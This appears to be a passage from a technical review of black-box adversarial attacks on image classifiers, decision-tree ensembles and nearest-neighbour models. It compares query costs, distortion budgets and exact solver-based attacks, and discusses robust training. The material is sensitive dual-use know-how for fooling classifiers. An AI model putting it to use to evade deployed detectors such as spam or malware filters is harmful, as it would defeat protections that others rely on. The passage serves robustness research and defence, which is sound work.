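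In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as one with full access. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After querying the classifier, the attacker must choose a perturbation for every possible input without querying it again.

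The proof counts outcomes. After q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have seen at most 2^q different sequences of replies and so can choose among at most 2^q plans. If no single plan works against more than a share w of the classifiers that training might have produced, and the attacker may fail with probability κ, then

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/w).

The logarithm keeps this number small. If the best plan works against one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the bound is 20 queries. The bound is even weaker when the classifier returns scores, because each reply carries more information. A single probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, which lowers the bound from 20 queries to 3.

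Głuch and Urbanke obtain a much stronger result for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one per class, and the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby training examples, so what the attacker learns in one place does not help elsewhere. This, rather than the classifier's step-function output, is why the attacker needs so many queries.

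These bounds don't apply to DFA, which attacks one image at a time and queries the classifier throughout the attack. An attacker who needs only one adversarial image doesn't have to know the whole decision boundary.

### Greedy search over corners

The guarantee behind Parsimonious depends on submodularity, which requires that the gain from switching a block never grow as more blocks are switched. A classic result shows that when no single switch improves a non-negative submodular function, either the current pattern or its exact opposite reaches at least a third of the best possible value. The attack's loss isn't submodular, so Moon and colleagues rely on an approximate version.

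A second-order approximation of the loss shows when the property nearly holds. Let H_ij be the second derivative of the loss with respect to coordinates i and j. If coordinate j switches from −ε to +ε, the gain from switching i changes by

4ε²H_ij.

The loss is submodular if none of these cross terms is positive. The gains are roughly proportional to ε, so halving the budget halves the gains but quarters the interactions. The approximation is therefore best for small budgets and smooth networks.

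Reaching a third of the best loss may not be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose the best corner lowers the correct class's probability to 22%, a cross-entropy loss of 1.5. A third of that loss is 0.5, a probability of 61%, so the classifier is still right.

The argument fails completely for a tree whose output changes only when two pixels both cross their thresholds. Switching either pixel alone leaves the output the same, so a greedy search doesn't keep the first change and never tests the two together.

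### Label-only search over corners

Liu and colleagues analyse attacks such as RayS by how well their pattern of signs matches the signs of the true gradient. Their first theorem concerns random patterns. To get one whose cosine similarity with the gradient is at least ζ, with failure probability δ, it is enough to draw

ln(1/δ) · e^(Cdζ²)

of them, where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, a similarity of 0.1 and an even chance of success, that is 15 trillion patterns at C = 1. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, apparently a slip for 1.5 × 10¹³.) The bound is loose. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, a normal approximation gives about 47 million. Either number is far too large for an attack, and RayS doesn't draw patterns at random anyway.

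Their second theorem covers the version of RayS that flips ever smaller stretches of the image. It guarantees that the final pattern matches the gradient's signs to some degree if the errors in choosing stretches add up to less than the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a tree ensemble, the gradient's absolute values sum to zero, so the guarantee does not apply.

The analysis then compares RayS's equal splits with DPAttack, which flips regions that follow its initial pattern. Suppose the true signs form K coherent blocks, and block k has |B_k| of the d coordinates. Recovering all the signs takes at least the order of

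Σ log₂(d/|B_k|)

queries with equal splits, and at most the order of Σγ_k with DPAttack, where γ_k is the number of regions in the initial pattern that overlap block k. Liu and colleagues measured about 16 to 17 for the logarithm and about 1 for γ_k on ImageNet, which suggests a large saving.

Liu and colleagues' own measurements make the comparison less convincing. Where the gradient is largest, the blocks shrink to about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. A one-pixel block overlaps exactly one region whatever the initial pattern looks like, so a γ_k of 1 doesn't indicate a good match. And if a region covers several pixels whose true signs differ, flipping the whole region can't get them all right. Liu and colleagues also note that attacks don't need full recovery. Earlier work found that getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries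 was enough for success rates above 70%. The theorem therefore addresses the number of queries for full recovery, which an attacker rarely needs.

### Plateaus

A plateau is a region where all inputs get the same score. While a search stays on one, the answers tell it nothing about where to go next, and the attacker could have written the whole list of queries in advance. If N candidates include K successes and nothing indicates where they are, trying them in any order takes

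(N + 1)/(K + 1)

queries on average. This holds for genetic algorithms, model fitting and range narrowing alike. A gradient doesn't help either, since it is zero on a plateau.

How many queries this takes depends on how the classifier combines its steps. Suppose an input has ten pixels, the budget is 10 levels, and each pixel must rise by at least 6 levels to cross a threshold. Five of the 21 possible changes to a pixel are large enough. If a single tree changes its answer only when all ten pixels have crossed, random integer changes succeed once in about 1.7 million draws. Random corners succeed once in 1,024 draws, because each pixel moves up or down by the full 10 levels and so has a one-in-two chance of crossing.

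Now suppose ten trees each test one pixel and the ensemble adds up their scores. Crossing any threshold then improves the total, so the attacker can work on one pixel at a time, which takes an average of 4.2 queries per pixel, or 42 in all. Both classifiers are step functions with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and they use the same ten thresholds.

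## Controlled comparisons of success and query cost on neural networks

Since the theorems give DFA no useful guarantee, the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Bu and colleagues tested it on the neural network Inception-v3, using the 100 photographs from their audit and a budget of 10 levels. They also tested it on LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 200 MNIST images and a budget of 64 levels. They ran the rival attacks with the inventors' code and mostly with the published settings.

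### Valid images, not fewer queries

The table gives the results on Inception-v3. The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) change per coordinate in untargeted attacks, calculated from the mean squared errors in the paper. Bandits has no targeted version.

| Attack | True success, untargeted | True success, targeted | Average queries, untargeted | Average queries, targeted | Typical change in levels |
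|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 96% | 4,746 | 12,740 | 4.1 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 84% | 4,008 | 12,369 | 6.4 |
| NES-PGD | 77% | 47% | 4,741 | 13,421 | 7.4 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 43% | 2,224 | 14,322 | 7.7 |
| Bandits | 12% | – | 4,595 | – | 9.5 |
| ZOO | 5% | 5% | 85,368 | 203,683 | 1.1 |

On real-valued images, GenAttack and NES-PGD fooled the network on all 100 photographs in both untargeted and targeted attacks, while DFA failed on one untargeted and four targeted. The order changes after conversion to integers because some of the other attacks' images no longer fooled the network, whereas all of DFA's successful images still did. DFA then leads GenAttack by six images in untargeted attacks, which could be chance in a sample of 100, and by twelve in targeted attacks, which is less likely to be chance.

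DFA needed slightly more queries than GenAttack in both targeted and untargeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, it also needed more than twice as many as AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that searches a compressed space. But DFA changed the images less than any rival except ZOO, and most of ZOO's images no longer fooled the networks after conversion.

Dividing all the queries by the number of usable images gives a fairer comparison. GenAttack's 100 untargeted runs took about 400,800 queries and produced 93 usable images, or 4,310 queries per usable image. Its targeted attacks took 14,725 per usable image. DFA took about 4,800 for untargeted attacks and 13,300 for targeted ones if the published averages include its failed runs. If the averages leave those runs out, and each ran to the cap of 90,005 queries, the figures rise to about 5,700 and 16,500. DFA succeeded on more of the photographs than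 GenAttack, but it did not clearly need fewer queries per usable image.

On MNIST, DFA succeeded on every image, averaging 817 queries in untargeted attacks and 1,593 in targeted ones. Bu and colleagues compared it with two attacks by another group. FD, which estimates the gradient from queries and follows it, succeeded in 94.5% of untargeted attacks and 72% of targeted ones, using 1,568 queries, two for each of the 784 pixels. FD-PSO, which uses particle swarm optimization, succeeded in 46.5% and 6.5% with 10,000 queries. All of the adversarial images from both attacks still worked after conversion to integers, so rounding doesn't explain DFA's lead on MNIST. But FD changed the images somewhat less than DFA did, especially in targeted attacks.

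Attacks through a substitute model did badly on Inception-v3. Bu and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-50 and submitted them to Inception-v3. With the fast gradient sign method, 38% of the untargeted images and 2% of the targeted ones worked. They suggest that the two models differed too much in architecture and training data. Still, 38% is a high success rate for so few queries, since an attacker who already has a substitute needs only one query to check each image.

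White-box access raised the success rate only slightly. BIM, which follows the true gradient in whole levels, reached 100% in untargeted attacks and 99% in targeted ones, compared with DFA's 99% and 96%. Without the gradient, DFA needs thousands of queries per image.

### An attacker who rounds before querying

Bu and colleagues' comparison puts the other attacks at a disadvantage in one respect. Those attacks queried the network with real-valued images and stopped at the first success, and only then was the result converted to integers. An attacker who rounds every candidate before submitting it would see the score of the image that can be saved, and could continue if the rounded version failed. Anyone attacking a service that accepts only ordinary image files has to work this way.

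GenAttack would probably gain the most from rounding candidates during the search, because it compares whole images and doesn't rely on tiny differences between them. Its typical change was 6.4 levels, and rounding to the nearest integer usually moves a value by only about 0.3 levels, so rounding should hardly affect which candidates score best. GenAttack had already found a real-valued success for each of the 16 targeted photographs it lost. A few more generations, at about six queries each, might have recovered many of them, which would remove most of DFA's advantage. Bu and colleagues didn't test GenAttack with this change. Evolution strategies and particle swarms could round their candidates in the same way.

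Rounding before each query can hurt attacks that estimate a gradient more than it helps them. On a stored image, rounding removes probes smaller than half a level, so the attack gets the same score twice and estimates a slope of zero.

After a few steps, the attack's working image has fractional values, and some pairs of probes fall on either side of a rounding point. For a pixel at 120.4, probing a quarter of a level in each direction gives 120.65 and 120.15, which round to 121 and 120. The scores then differ by the effect of a whole level, but the attack divides that difference by half a level and gets about twice the true slope. Over many pixels, these doubled slopes roughly balance the zeros from pairs that round to the same value, but the estimate is much noisier.

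Larger probes are less likely to be lost to rounding. If NES draws its probes from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 2.55 levels, only about 16% of the changes to a stored image round to zero. But the attacker then measures the slope over a wider interval, so the estimate is less accurate where the network's response curves. NES-PGD's 4,741 queries is the figure for an attacker who can submit fractional pixel values, and the method could need many more against a service that accepts only integers. In the audit, forcing its steps to whole levels multiplied its queries by 17. ZOO, AutoZOOM and Bandits could also need more queries against such a service, depending on the size of their probes.

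### Unequal limits and missing rivals

ZOO and AutoZOOM don't support a limit on the largest change to any coordinate, so Bu and colleagues gave them an L2 limit of 20 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is about the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 10 levels. The two tools could therefore use practically every perturbation available to DFA, as well as larger changes to fewer pixels. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the tools' task easier. With a limit of 12, AutoZOOM's average for untargeted attacks rose from 2,224 queries to 4,971, slightly more than DFA's. Even this tighter limit was fairly generous, since DFA's own perturbations had an average L2 distance of 8.33.

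The comparison also leaves out Square Attack and Parsimonious, both from 2019. Both search corners, so at a budget of 10 levels they would have produced integer images without any conversion. In published results on Inception-v3 and two other ImageNet networks, summarised by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) in *Back in Black*, Square Attack failed less often and needed far fewer queries than Bandits, Parsimonious and other attacks. Bandits used about as many queries as DFA in Bu and colleagues' test, so Square Attack would probably need fewer than DFA, although this inference combines two experiments with different set-ups.

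Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed 20 black-box attacks published since 2019 and found that new papers often don't compare their attack with other leading ones. They also collect the results from those papers and explain when two success rates can be fairly compared, which depends on what each attacker could see and change.

### Seven general-purpose optimisers

In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) held the task fixed and changed only the optimiser. They thought an earlier benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which compared complete attacks, had left the effect of the optimiser under-explored. They tested a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two newer methods, the Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each run used 500 candidates for up to 500 rounds, a maximum of about 250,000 queries, with score feedback.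 The optimisers could change every pixel by any real number within the perturbation budget.

With a light penalty on the size of the perturbation, the results for untargeted attacks were:

| Images and network | Budget in levels | Weakest optimiser | Strongest optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like network | 2.55 | 0% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like network | 25.5 | 26% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like network | 51 | 53% | 97% |
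| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.55 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 25.5 | 50% | 90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 51 | 85% | 100% |

The genetic algorithm was strongest or tied for strongest at both larger budgets. The samples seem to have been small, since the success rates are all multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet. Zarzecki and Arabas ran every optimiser with a software library's default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

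These success rates are low for such large budgets. GenAttack, also a genetic algorithm, fooled Inception-v3 on all 100 photographs at 10 levels before conversion. The networks differ, but GenAttack also searches a small grid on large images, whereas the seven optimisers treated each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet input as a separate variable. This suggests the choice of search space matters at least as much as the choice of optimiser.

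Zarzecki and Arabas say they report the number of queries up to the first success, averaged over successful runs. Without the penalty, this average is exactly 1.0 for every optimiser that succeeded on CIFAR-10. Differential evolution is very unlikely to have fooled the network with its first query on 22 different images, so the unit is more likely a round of 500 candidates. In that case, all of those successes came in the first round, when the candidates were still close to random noise, and later rounds added none. The genetic algorithm's average of 4.2 at 51 levels, with the penalty, would then mean about 2,100 queries.

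They also ran a simple local search many times on the same image with different random seeds. The runs ended at different perturbations of varying quality, which they take as evidence that the problem has many local optima. A result from one run per image therefore depends partly on the random seed.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Recent averages are often far below DFA's, but they come from different tasks. The table sets them beside DFA's result for untargeted attacks.

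| Attack | Feedback | Network and images | Budget in levels | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Scores | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 10 | 4,746 | 99% |
| GRAPE (2026) | Scores | MNIST network | 76.5 | 216 | – |
| GRAPE (2026) | Scores | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51 | 341 | – |
| RayS, 2026 test | Label only | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12.75 | 431 | 97.5% |
| ADBA, 2026 test | Label only | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12.75 | 236 | 99% |
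| DPAttack (2026) | Label only | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12.75 | 180 | 100% |

The figures for GRAPE come from Suwandi and Yin, who compared it with eight other methods, including plain random search. Random search took 1,971 queries on MNIST and 3,222 on CIFAR-10. GRAPE is about nine times as fast, but a task that random search can finish in a few thousand queries is fairly easy. Much of that ease comes from the budgets, since 51 levels is a fifth of the full range. DFA's comparison has no random-search baseline, so we can't tell from it how hard the task was at 10 levels.

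The three label-only results come from Liu and colleagues, who tested 200 photographs with a cap of 3,000 queries per image. The DPAttack row shows the version that chooses its block size during the attack. Liu and colleagues gave another version the fixed block size with the best average success, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. Small differences in this test mean little. When the cap rose from 300 to 400 queries, the success rate of HSJA, an older label-only attack, fell from 20% to 16.5%, which can only be random variation between runs.

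DPAttack's low query count is largely due to its starting direction, which requires no queries. The decision boundary was on average about 20 levels away along that direction, compared with about 132 along RayS's starting direction, which brightens the whole image evenly. The budget was 12.75 levels, so DPAttack started much closer to success.

Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, collect published average query counts for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. For attacks that use the classifier's scores, they list 1,632 queries for NES, 1,665 for SimBA-DCT and 401 for Square Attack. But these attacks had different distortion limits. For Square Attack, they give both an L2 limit of 5 and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, so it's unclear which one the 401 queries refer to.

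Papers may not even count queries in the same way, as Sarkar and colleagues' own attack, RLAB, shows. At each step, it measures how distorting each small patch of the image changes the probability of the correct class, and a trained agent then decides how many patches to change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Sarkar and colleagues call this measurement an inexpensive query because a graphics processor can handle all the patches in parallel, but a service that charges per image would count every distorted copy. If RLAB's average counts the whole measurement as one query, it can't be compared with the others.

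### Why averages over successes mislead

Liu and colleagues, like Sarkar and colleagues, average query counts over successful attacks only. An attack that fails on every difficult image looks efficient because only the easy images enter its average. Liu and colleagues point this out when comparing DPAttack with Bounce, an attack that estimates the orientation of the decision boundary from random samples.

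With a cap of 100 queries, one version of Bounce succeeded on 16% of the 200 images and DPAttack on 66%. Bounce's successful runs used fewer queries, with a mean of 23 and a median of 6, compared with 31 and 20 for DPAttack. If every failed run used all 100 queries, Bounce used about 17,500 queries for 32 successes, or 548 per success, and DPAttack used about 10,900 for 132, or 83 per success.

Success rates at a fixed cap avoid this problem, but the measured advantage depends on the cap. With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of the images, ADBA on 22.5% and RayS on 16.5%. With 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5%, 93.5% and 89.5%. An attacker limited to a few dozen queries has good reason to prefer DPAttack, but the choice matters much less with a thousand.

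### What an attacker can trade for fewer queries

DPAttack needs less than a twentieth as many queries as DFA on average, even though it uses only labels, which contain less information than a full set of scores. One reason is that DPAttack makes larger changes. It moves every pixel by the same amount, up to 12.75 levels, while DFA's typical change was 4.1. The networks also differ, so the two results don't show how many extra queries an attack needs without scores.

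*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off between queries and distortion by reporting how close each attack has come to the original image after a fixed number of queries, averaged over 1,000 photographs. The paper's attacks use only labels and look for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. ARS-OPT, the basic version, adds momentum, so each step also depends on the direction of earlier ones. ARS-OPT-S draws its random test directions from a grid of 56 by 56 pixels in three channels, which has 9,408 values instead of the full 268,203. PARS-OPT also uses gradients from substitute models, and the results below use two.

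The table gives average L2 distances on the 0-to-1 scale for Inception-v4, which takes images of the same size as Inception-v3.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 4,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 24.2 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 12.3 |

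The number of queries an attack needs thus depends heavily on the distance limit. ARS-OPT-S needs about 2,000 queries to reach an average distance of 25, and 10,000 to reach about 4. Targeted attacks need many more queries. After 2,000 queries, even the best of the three methods was still more than four times as far away as in untargeted attacks.

The smaller grid helped ARS-OPT at every stage and cut the final untargeted distance by more than half. It didn't always help once the attacker had substitute models. When Xu and colleagues used the grid with the same two models, the untargeted distance after 2,000 queries rose from 9.9 to 20.5, and the distance after 10,000 queries rose from 3.1 to 3.5.

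Substitute models save the most queries at the start. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT was ahead after 2,000 queries, but by 20,000 ARS-OPT-S, which uses no substitute, had come much closer to the original images. On the Swin Transformer, which has a different design, ARS-OPT-S was ahead of PARS-OPT in targeted attacks from 2,000 queries onwards. An attacker with few queries and a good substitute should therefore use it, while one with many queries may do better with the smaller grid alone.

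Xu and colleagues measured these distances on real-valued images at the decision boundary, where rounding is most likely to undo the attack. An attacker who needs integer images would have to stop slightly beyond the boundary or use more queries to repair the rounded image, so the distances in the table are probably somewhat too low for integer attacks.

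## Experiments on classifiers that have no useful gradient

Bu and colleagues tested DFA only on neural networks, so the claim that it can attack non-differentiable classifiers rests on its design. They mention attacks on classifiers for PDF files, malware, spam and speech, but treat them as a separate subject because each type of classifier has its own characteristics. The evidence on models without a useful gradient comes from other attacks, on decision trees, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Some of these attacks need only queries, while others use the model's thresholds to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The other attacks can be compared against that minimum.

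### An example with three votes

Take a classifier with two integer features, x₁ and x₂, each from 0 to 10. It counts three votes:

- one if x₁ is at least 5
- one if x₂ is at least 4
- one if x₂ is at least 7

Each vote comes from a stump, a decision tree with a single question. The score is the number of votes, and the classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least two and class 0 otherwise.

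The input (3, 3) gets no votes. Of the four one-unit steps from it, only raising x₂ to 4 adds a vote. A search that moves one unit at a time would take that step and then get stuck at (3, 4), because no single step from there adds a second vote.

With a budget of 4, both features can range from 0 to 7, which gives 64 inputs. Of these, 44 have a different score from the original and 17 belong to class 1. The nearest of the 17 is (5, 4), at an L-infinity distance of 2. DFA would draw each change at random from −4 to 4, and 18 of the 81 combinations change the class. At least one of its usual five opening draws would therefore succeed 72% of the time.

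Wide draws work here because they jump across the flat stretches that stop a local search. The advantage shrinks quickly when many thresholds have to be crossed at once, as in the earlier ten-pixel example. It also depends on the feedback: if the classifier returns only labels, 47 of the 64 inputs get the same label as the original, and (3, 4) looks no better than (3, 3).

### A label-only attack on boosted trees

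Cheng and colleagues tested their attack, which measures the distance to the decision boundary, on two boosted-tree models, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One model separated two classes in HIGGS, a table of particle-physics measurements, and the other recognised MNIST digits with 98.09% accuracy.

| Model | Queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
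| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

The same attack on a neural network for MNIST ended at an average distance of 1.01 after about 126,000 queries. The attack therefore fooled the trees with a change about half as large, using about a quarter of the queries. The two models also differed in accuracy, so the comparison is only rough.

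On HIGGS, the distance halved between the first and last rows. On MNIST, it fell by only a tenth while the number of queries rose sixfold. The query results don't show whether the attack had come close to the smallest possible change or had got stuck, and finding out requires an exact method.

### Why one tree is easy and an ensemble is hard

An attacker who can read a single decision tree can find the smallest adversarial change directly. Each leaf, the end of a chain of tests, covers a box of inputs with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For each leaf with a wrong answer, the attacker finds the point in its box nearest to the original input, then keeps the nearest of these points. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, so this takes very little time.

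An ensemble's output depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree, and each possible combination of leaves corresponds to a region of the input space. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound of L^T regions for T trees with L leaves each. For 1,000 trees of depth 4, the bound is 16^1,000, or about 10^1,204. Most combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring the same pixel to be both below 100 and above 150, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones are possible.

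*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding an input that gets a positive score from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem with m clauses that each contain three yes-or-no variables. Solving it means finding values that make every clause true. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs +1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The sum of the outputs is positive only if all the clauses are true, so a fast way to find an input with a positive score would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

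The difficulty comes from trees that combine several features. An ensemble of stumps is easy because each stump tests one feature, so the attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately. In the voting example, a budget of 1 allows one vote from x₂ and none from x₁. A budget of 2 allows one from each, so the smallest L-infinity distance is 2.

For general ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a minimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then pass it to a standard solver. The voting example needs three variables that can be 0 or 1. Let p₁ be 1 if x₁ is below 5, p₂ be 1 if x₂ is below 4, and p₃ be 1 if x₂ is below 7. Starting from (3, 3), the program for the smallest total change is to minimise

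2(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + 3(1 − p₃)

subject to

p₂ ≤ p₃ and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1.

Each coefficient is the amount that crossing a threshold adds to the objective. Raising x₁ to 5 adds 2, raising x₂ to 4 adds 1, and raising x₂ further to 7 adds another 3. The first condition prevents x₂ from being both below 4 and at least 7, and the second requires at least two votes. Only three settings satisfy both conditions, with totals of 3, 4 and 6, and the lowest total is for (5, 4).

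Deeper trees need extra variables to mark the active leaf. Each tree must have exactly one active leaf, and that leaf must match the results of the tests above it. The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster.

An exact solver can also prove that an attack is impossible. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that no adversarial example exists if the solver determines that no setting satisfies the conditions.

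### Heuristics beside exact distances

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested an L-infinity version of Cheng and colleagues' attack on ordinary tree models. On single trees for three small tabular datasets, the attack came close to the exact minimum, finding changes 8% to 14% larger. On boosted ensembles for five datasets, its changes were 7% to 163% larger than the minimum. The largest gap was on a 1,000-tree model that tells handwritten twos from sixes, where the attack needed an average change of 43 levels and the minimum was 16.

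Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compared more attacks. Their own, LT-Attack, requires full access to the trees. It describes an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches in the trees, and works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random inputs that the model gets wrong, and move each closer to the original by binary search.
2. List the leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree and correspond to at least one possible input.
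3. Among those with a wrong answer, move to the one whose box lies nearest to the original.
4. Repeat until no such move brings the input closer, then try small random changes to get out of a dead end.

In the voting example, the closest input with all three votes is (5, 7), 4 units from the original. Dropping the vote for x₂ ≥ 7 leads to (5, 4). Dropping either of the remaining votes would return the input to class 0, so the search stops at (5, 4), which is the best possible answer.

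The table gives average L-infinity distances for MNIST, converted to levels. The robust model comes from Chen and colleagues' training method.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | Labels | 50 | 131 |
| HSJA | Labels | 30 | 99 |
| Cube | Scores | 14 | 75 |
| LT-Attack | The trees | 7 | 74 |
| Exact solver | The trees | 3.6 | 69 |

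On the ordinary model, SignOPT, a later version of Cheng and colleagues' attack, found changes about 14 times as large as necessary. LT-Attack's changes were about twice as large as necessary, but it took 0.24 seconds per image, while the solver took 375. Because the solver is so slow, its average for this model covers only 50 images, while the other averages cover 500.

Random forests, whose trees are trained independently, were easier to attack almost optimally. On nine datasets, LT-Attack's average L2 distance was at most 7% above the exact minimum, and on several it matched the minimum to three decimal places.

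Boundary-following attacks get stuck on tree ensembles because the decision boundary consists of flat faces that meet at right angles. Reaching a closer adversarial example may first require moving away from the original image, and an attack that accepts only improvements doesn't make that move. Zhang and colleagues also tested a search that moves one feature at a time past its nearest threshold. On MNIST, its average L2 distance was about twice that of LT-Attack, which can change several features in one move if that brings a single tree to a new leaf.

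Of these attacks, Cube is the most similar to DFA. It moves a few randomly chosen coordinates to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead. On ordinary trees, the adversarial examples it finds differ from the original image by an average of 14 levels, far below the 64 levels that Bu and colleagues allowed DFA on digits. If DFA works about as well as Cube, it should have little trouble with such a model at that budget. On the robust model, the smallest change that produces an adversarial example averages 69 levels, so some images have no adversarial example within 64 levels.

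Cube can also fail badly. On a small breast-cancer dataset, its average distance was 0.53 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.26 for both label-only attacks and an exact minimum of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues call it unreliable on some datasets.

The choice of attack affects how good a defence looks. On MNIST, robust training made the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer 2.6 times as large when measured by SignOPT, but 19 times as large when measured by the exact solver. SignOPT, the weaker attack, overestimated the robustness of both models, but it overestimated the ordinary model's much more and so hid most of the improvement. This may be because ordinary training leaves many narrow misclassified regions close to the data, which a sampling attack easily misses.

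Exact results are also easier to reproduce. For the ordinary model that tells twos from sixes, Chen and colleagues report an exact distance of 0.064, and Zhang and colleagues report 0.065. Their label-only results for that task, which come from different versions of the attack, are 0.168 and 0.480 respectively.

### Fragile trees and ways to harden them

Kantchelian and colleagues compared boosted trees and a random forest with five other kinds of model on the same task. They used 100 images that all the models classified correctly and measured distance in four ways. By every measure, the two tree models took the smallest changes to fool, although their error rates of 0.25% and 0.20% were as low as the neural network's. So the lack of a gradient forced the attacker to use a different method but did not make the trees robust.

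This comparison puts the trees at a disadvantage because their distances are exact minimums, while those for the neural network and for a support vector machine, the hardest model to fool by most measures, are only the smallest that a heuristic search found. A better attack might narrow the difference. But the trees were also more fragile than the benchmark's model made of 60 linear classifiers, for which the solver found exact minimums too.

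The usual way of growing a tree may explain some of the fragility. At each step, the training program picks the split that best separates the training examples, regardless of how close they lie to the threshold. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points. One split classifies eight correctly, but an attacker limited to small changes can move any of the ten across the threshold, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but no change within the same limit makes it misclassify those seven.

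Robust training scores each possible split by its worst case within a chosen budget. Only examples closer to the threshold than the budget can change sides, so the worst case is quick to approximate. On the task with twos and sixes, the exact distance rose from 16 to 80 levels while accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. Accuracy fell more on other datasets, such as cod-rna, a table with eight features, where it went from 96.5% to 88.0%.

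Protecting a model against one kind of change can weaken it against others. This happened with an earlier defence, Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting, which adds altered images to the training set in every round, each with up to 28 changed pixels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had been trained on more than 11 million of them. It was then the most robust of all the models as measured by the number of changed pixels, but it was easier to fool than the original trees by the other three measures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trees from the first rounds, which had been trained on few useful adversarial examples, remained weak points in the ensemble.

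On the hardened model, the exact solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer, so Kantchelian and colleagues limited it to an hour per image and reported the smallest change it found. When the search is incomplete, the result is only an upper limit on the smallest possible change, like the result of any heuristic. Exact measurement can therefore be hardest on robust models, where it would be most useful.

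### Nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient either, because its answer stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest. Each training example has a cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other example, so n examples give n cells, each bounded by at most n − 1 flat faces. An attacker with the training data can find the point nearest the original input in every cell with a wrong label and choose the closest of these points, just as with the leaves of a single tree.

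Using the majority label among several neighbours makes this much harder. With three neighbours, every group of three training examples can have its own region, so 10,000 examples give up to 167 billion regions. Yang and colleagues therefore search only the regions around nearby training examples with a different label. They search 50 regions for three neighbours and 100 for random forests.

The experiments tested the attacks on nine two-class datasets, using 100 correctly classified inputs per model. Features ranged from 0 to 1, and distances were measured in the L-infinity norm. The baseline was Cheng and colleagues' label-only attack.

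| Model | Label-only attack compared with the region-based attack |
|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact minimum |
| Single decision tree | 1.3 to 2.0 times the exact minimum |
| Three nearest neighbours | 1.2 to 3.3 times the region-based result |
| Random forest | Larger on five datasets, smaller on three, equal on one |

Yang and colleagues found that, for one nearest neighbour, searching only nearby regions gave distances within 5% of the exact minimum. This also worked fairly well on forests. But when Zhang and colleagues tried it on boosted trees for full MNIST images, the average change was 251 of 255 levels. Yang and colleagues had reduced their images to 25 combined features, whereas two full-size digits nearly always differ at some pixel by almost the whole range from black to white. In a large ensemble, the region around each training image is probably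 also too small to extend far towards the image under attack.

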